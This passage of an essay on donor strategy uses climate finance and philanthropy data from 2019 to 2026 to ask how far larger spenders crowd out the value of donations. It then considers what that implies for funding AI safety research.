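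That calculation assumes that the withdrawn money leaves the field. Andreoni and Payne measured donations only to the charities that received grants, so some of the lost money may have gone to similar charities. A foundation with a fixed AI safety budget would probably move its money to another safety group. In that case the total still reaches $150 million and the next dollar still loses a full third of its value, even though donations to each subsidised charity fall.

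Withdrawing can also be the right decision. If the government now pays for a grantee's best work, a donor makes better use of the money by moving it to a neglected project. Donors can therefore be using their money well even when crowding out at individual charities is high, provided they have other useful projects to fund.

### Climate donors beside $2 trillion a year

Climate change offers a test on a much larger scale. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) counts what governments, companies, banks and households put into cutting emissions or adapting to climate change. ClimateWorks, a foundation that supports climate philanthropy, tracks charitable giving for cutting emissions (mitigation). *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) gives ClimateWorks' figures for foundations up to 2023, and *Giving to climate change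 mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) adds the figure for 2024.

| Year | Foundation giving for mitigation | All climate finance | Foundation giving per $1,000 of climate finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.7bn | $1,000bn | $1.70 |
| 2020 | $2.3bn | $1,021bn | $2.25 |
| 2021 | $3.4bn | $1,330bn | $2.56 |
| 2022 | $4.2bn | $1,627bn | $2.58 |
| 2023 | $4.8bn | $1,891bn | $2.54 |
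| 2024 | $6.0bn | $2,008bn | $2.99 |
| 2025 | – | $2,060bn (estimate) | – |

Individuals also give large sums, but estimates of their giving are much less certain. ClimateWorks' *Funding Trends 2021* (2021) put total giving by foundations and individuals at $6–10 billion in 2020. The estimate for 2023 was $9.3–15.8 billion, and ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) puts the 2024 total at $11.7–18.4 billion. Philanthropy has stayed between 0.5% and 1% of all climate finance.

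As larger spenders arrived, foundations' climate giving grew about 3.5-fold in five years, while total climate finance doubled. Applying the 1/*x* rule to yearly totals, a foundation dollar lost half its value over that period if all climate investment counts toward the total, and 72% if only foundation giving counts.

The same may be happening in AI safety. Private commitments could triple in 2026, while the public institutes' budgets have changed much less, so a donor who watches only governments could miss most of the crowding out.

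Foundations' share of climate finance depends heavily on what is included in the total. In 2024 about a sixth of climate finance came from households, mostly through purchases of electric vehicles and solar panels, which are no substitute for work such as a legal campaign against coal power. Foundation giving was equal to about 4.5% of the $134 billion in grants of every kind, fifteen times its share of total climate finance. Foundations also gave more than the multilateral climate funds that governments set up, which provided $3.4 billion.

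The data have other weaknesses. Abraham and colleagues count the full price of an electric car, while the International Energy Agency counts only the extra cost of an efficient vehicle. This is partly why their transport total is $492 billion and the agency's is $312 billion. India's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*, a submission to a United Nations finance committee, calls for a closer look at the scope and methods behind the $2 trillion headline figure.

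Estimates of charitable giving also change between editions. In November 2023, *Climate philanthropy report shows 'disappointing' lack of funding* (Beasley, 2023) reported that ClimateWorks had found mitigation funding stagnating overall. A year later, ClimateWorks' foundation series showed a 24% rise for 2022. The two may cover different sets of donors, but a donor who reacted to the first report could have misjudged how crowded the field was.

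### Whether donors kept their influence by steering larger money

Some climate philanthropists argue that the arrival of large budgets made their money more useful, because they could now influence how those budgets were spent. A donor who could build only a few wind farms might use the same money to change a law that decides where thousands of them go, or to push a government to support a technology it has ignored.

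According to Esmaeili and colleagues, public engagement was the best-funded supporting strategy between 2019 and 2023. Public engagement, governance, diplomacy and legal work together received about a fifth of foundation money for mitigation.

Renewable energy is the main success advocates of this approach can cite. Abraham and colleagues credit early policy support and investment with making it competitive. The cost of electricity from new solar panels fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024, so a donor who paid for panels in 2010 would have done better to wait until 2024, when the same money bought roughly ten times as much electricity. Early donors could instead have made every later dollar go further by helping to win the subsidies that brought the cost down. Energy investment was $954 billion in 2024, so even a 0.01% improvement in what that money achieves is worth about $95 million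 a year.

However, nobody knows how much of the fall in solar power's costs came from donors. Governments subsidised it partly to create jobs and improve energy security, and manufacturers cut costs to win customers. If the subsidies would have passed anyway, the donors achieved little.

Estimates of leverage in climate finance all face this difficulty. Abraham and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 70 deals in developing countries that involved "catalytic equity", an investment that takes the first losses so that ordinary investors will join. For each dollar of catalytic equity, the deals had about $9 of total equity and $30 of total project spending. If we assume that $50 of project spending avoids one tonne of carbon dioxide, the cost per tonne depends on how much of the $30 the catalytic dollar caused.

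| Share of the $30 that the donor's dollar caused | Extra project spending | Cost per tonne avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30 | $1.67 |
| 10% | $3 | $17 |
| 3.3% | $1 | $50 |

The highest cost is 30 times the lowest, and we can't tell from the deals which row is right. An analysis of completed deals also tends to miss failed attempts to attract investors. Several funders in the same deal, such as a foundation, a development bank and a government, may each claim the same $30. In the donor's favour, an equity investor may get the money back and use it again.

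Advocacy estimates are built the same way, but on even weaker evidence. A donor multiplies the money at stake by the chance that a campaign changed the decision, and no one observes that chance. If ten groups campaign for a law worth $10 billion and each claims to have raised the law's chances of passing by 20 percentage points, their claims add up to twice the law's value. Donors who see an estimate of very high leverage should check who else claims credit for the same result.

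Governments, public banks and state-owned companies supplied about 52% of climate finance in 2019–20 and 38% in 2023–24. That works out at about $263 of public money for every foundation dollar in the earlier period and $137 in the later one. If foundations compete with each other to influence public money, their leverage per dollar has fallen by about half on this rough measure. The ratio is still very large, so the argument for steering public money could hold even though it has weakened.

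### Where climate money piled up

Energy, transport and buildings receive nearly 95% of climate mitigation finance. They have proven technologies and clear ways of earning money, which have attracted lenders. Commercial banks and other financial institutions increased their climate finance from $222 billion in 2019 to $572 billion in 2024. Abraham and colleagues urge public funders not to compete with private capital in such mature sectors and to support sectors that still struggle to attract it.

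Industry is one of the neglected sectors, receiving about $29 billion of climate finance in 2024 compared with $954 billion for energy. If a donor's money simply joins the total, the 1/*x* rule makes a dollar for industry about 33 times as valuable as one for energy. But if only foundation money counts, the ratio is 4.6, because foundations gave $1.8 billion to clean electricity and $390 million to industry between 2019 and 2023. The larger ratio is more relevant to a donor paying for equipment, while the smaller one is closer for a donor paying for policy research. Neither ratio accounts for any difference in the size or difficulty of the two problems.

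Donors have moved only partly towards the neglected areas. Clean electricity was still the best-funded sector in 2024, at $840 million. Methane and other "super pollutants" cause around half of global warming, but foundations gave an average of only about $85 million a year to tackle them in 2019–2023, less than 3% of the total. This funding grew faster than foundation funding for any other sector, which suggests some donors noticed the gap.

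The response is clearer in climate adaptation, which attracted 3% of all climate finance in 2024. Foundations gave it at least $600 million in 2023, about 11% of their combined giving for mitigation and adaptation. They therefore put a much higher share of their money into this neglected area than larger spenders did.

The geographical record is worse, because many donors gave where others already spent the most. Menon and Dooley report that more than 70% of foundation money aimed at a single country or region in 2024 went to the United States and Europe. Esmaeili and colleagues had put the share at 60% for 2019–2023. Advanced economies and China account for around 80% of climate finance.

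Directing money to neglected places is harder than a ratio suggests. Menon lists the obstacles foundations face in Africa, Asia and Latin America: too few grantees ready for money, limited capacity to vet them, restrictions set by boards, and the cost of complying with several countries' rules. Some places are neglected because money is hard to spend well there. A donor who funds local experts and organisations may have to wait years before those recipients can use much more money.

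The advantage of giving to a neglected area can shrink quickly once donors are able to spend there. Foundation money for food and agriculture in Africa rose from $30 million in 2023 to nearly $80 million in 2024. Under the 1/*x* rule, with *x* as the yearly total, the next foundation dollar was worth more than 60% less in 2024 than in 2023. An early safety donor who finds an unpopular area should expect a similar drop if other donors agree with the choice.

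### The retreats of 2025 and 2026

Large climate spenders have also withdrawn. In the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the US Congress promised about $370 billion for clean energy, but in 2025 it voted to end many of the law's tax credits early. The same year, President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement for a second time.

Other governments cut spending too. International public climate finance grew by 33% in 2022 and 20% in 2023, then fell by 6% in 2024. Total aid from rich countries fell by about $52 billion (23%) in 2025, to $174 billion, the steepest yearly drop on record, according to preliminary figures cited by Abraham and colleagues. The United States, Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Japan accounted for 96% of the drop. It was nearly nine times what foundations give to mitigation, although only part of that aid would have gone to climate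 work.

The losses continued in 2026. In April, the Global Environment Facility, through which governments pay for environmental projects in poorer countries, raised only $3.9 billion for its next funding period. That was its lowest total in 20 years, according to *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) by NRDC, an American environmental group. NRDC also warns that the United States is trying to undermine the development banks' climate work.

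These cuts reversed some of the crowding for donors who stayed. International public climate finance for the world's least developed countries fell by 24% in 2024. For a donor funding the same work there, the 1/*x* rule implies that the next dollar is about 32% more valuable than the year before. The people those countries could no longer help lost far more than the donor gained in impact. The cuts also reduce the value of grants that relied on public money, such as a training scheme for staff whom a government no longer plans to hire.

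Private funders can leave just as suddenly. Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's climate organisation, closed its climate programme in March 2025. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, responded with $3.5 million, the main funding to launch a new group called the Innovation Initiative, according to its *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025). A modest sum could help start a successor because it was available when a larger funder left. This is the best argument in the climate record for keeping a reserve, which could also have helped organisations that lost FTX's money in 2022.

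Founders Pledge says it looks for investments that work in several possible futures and do best where progress is most needed. This resembles weighting AI timelines by leverage, in which a donor gives extra weight to the futures where others do too little. Founders Pledge invested $40 million in 2025 and plans to invest at least as much in 2026. The Founders Pledge report is also an appeal to the group's donors, so it presents the group's choices favourably.

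Breakthrough Energy's exit doesn't seem to have started a general retreat by private donors. Menon says early indicators suggest that climate giving held steady or rose in 2025, though ClimateWorks doesn't yet have complete data. Total climate finance also grew by an estimated 2.5%, which would be close to zero after inflation. Investment in renewable energy fell by 9.5%, driven by a decline in China during uncertainty over new pricing rules. Commercial demand thus kept total climate finance up even though the money that depended on politics fell.

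### How well climate predicts AI safety

Climate funding most resembles AI safety funding in where the money goes. Investors and governments paid for work with customers or visible results and gave less to poor countries and difficult industries. AI companies likewise have good reasons to align the products they sell, but few reasons to pay independent critics. In both fields, total funding is a poor guide to how much a donor's dollar can do for neglected work.

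Climate is also similar to AI safety in its political risk. American climate policy and the American AI institute's priorities both changed sharply with the presidency, so government spending on AI safety may not stay steady if transformative AI comes late.

Climate differs greatly from AI safety because it has a commercial market for solutions. Private investors and households supplied 62% of climate finance in 2023–24, mostly because solar power, efficient buildings and electric cars became worth buying. A business may pay for an AI system that follows instructions, but it can't buy a lower risk of AI takeover for itself alone. The growth of climate finance from $1 trillion to $2 trillion in five years is therefore a poor predictor of funding for safety research that no customer wants to buy.

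Results are also harder to measure in AI safety than in climate work. Engineers can estimate how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a wind farm avoids, and a donor can compare that with other projects, but there is no such unit for reducing the risk from misaligned AI. Larger AI safety budgets could therefore pay for irrelevant work for years before anyone noticed. This potentially makes it more valuable to influence how the money is spent, but it also makes it harder to know whether that influence worked.

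Better measurement also changes how crowding works. The 1/*x* rule suits problems of unknown cost, but climate researchers can at least estimate a range for theirs. Abraham and colleagues put the minimum investment needed at $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, about three times today's level. When the price of cutting another tonne of emissions is roughly known, another $1 trillion from other investors may barely lower what a donor's dollar can do. Climate donations may have kept much of their value for this reason, which doesn't apply to AI safety, so their record can't confirm or refute the 1/*x* rule.

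Large spenders can take decades to respond to a warning. Governments signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, but climate finance took another 32 years to pass $2 trillion. If transformative AI comes in 2040, it is only 14 years away. At the pace of climate finance, much of the large money for AI safety would arrive too late, and the field would be less crowded with funders than the long timeline suggests. But rapid AI progress could frighten legislators into spending sooner, as the anthrax letters did with biodefence.

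Climate change also has no single deadline. Every fraction of a degree matters, so avoiding a tonne of emissions in 2050 still does good, and a donor can correct a mistake later. Work to prevent AI takeover may be worthless if it finishes after the decisive systems exist. Late money therefore competes less with early donations in AI safety, because part of it will miss the deadline. The deadline also makes holding money in reserve riskier than it is in climate, where a donor who waits too long can still fund useful work.

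AI safety also currently has far less public money for donors to steer than climate does. The British and American AI institutes together have about 6 cents for each dollar that private donors may commit to AI safety in 2026, whereas climate has $137 of public money for each foundation dollar. Including other countries' institutes would raise the AI figure, but not by a factor of a thousand. To get the leverage that climate advocates claim, donors would have to influence the much larger budgets for developing and using AI, whose owners mostly have other aims.

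Using climate as the main example also biases the comparison. People study it partly because larger spenders arrived. A cause that never attracted them leaves no comparable record of public budgets and is easy to overlook. A donor who learned only from climate would therefore overestimate the chance that larger spenders will come, and would undervalue their own dollar in the futures where nobody else pays.
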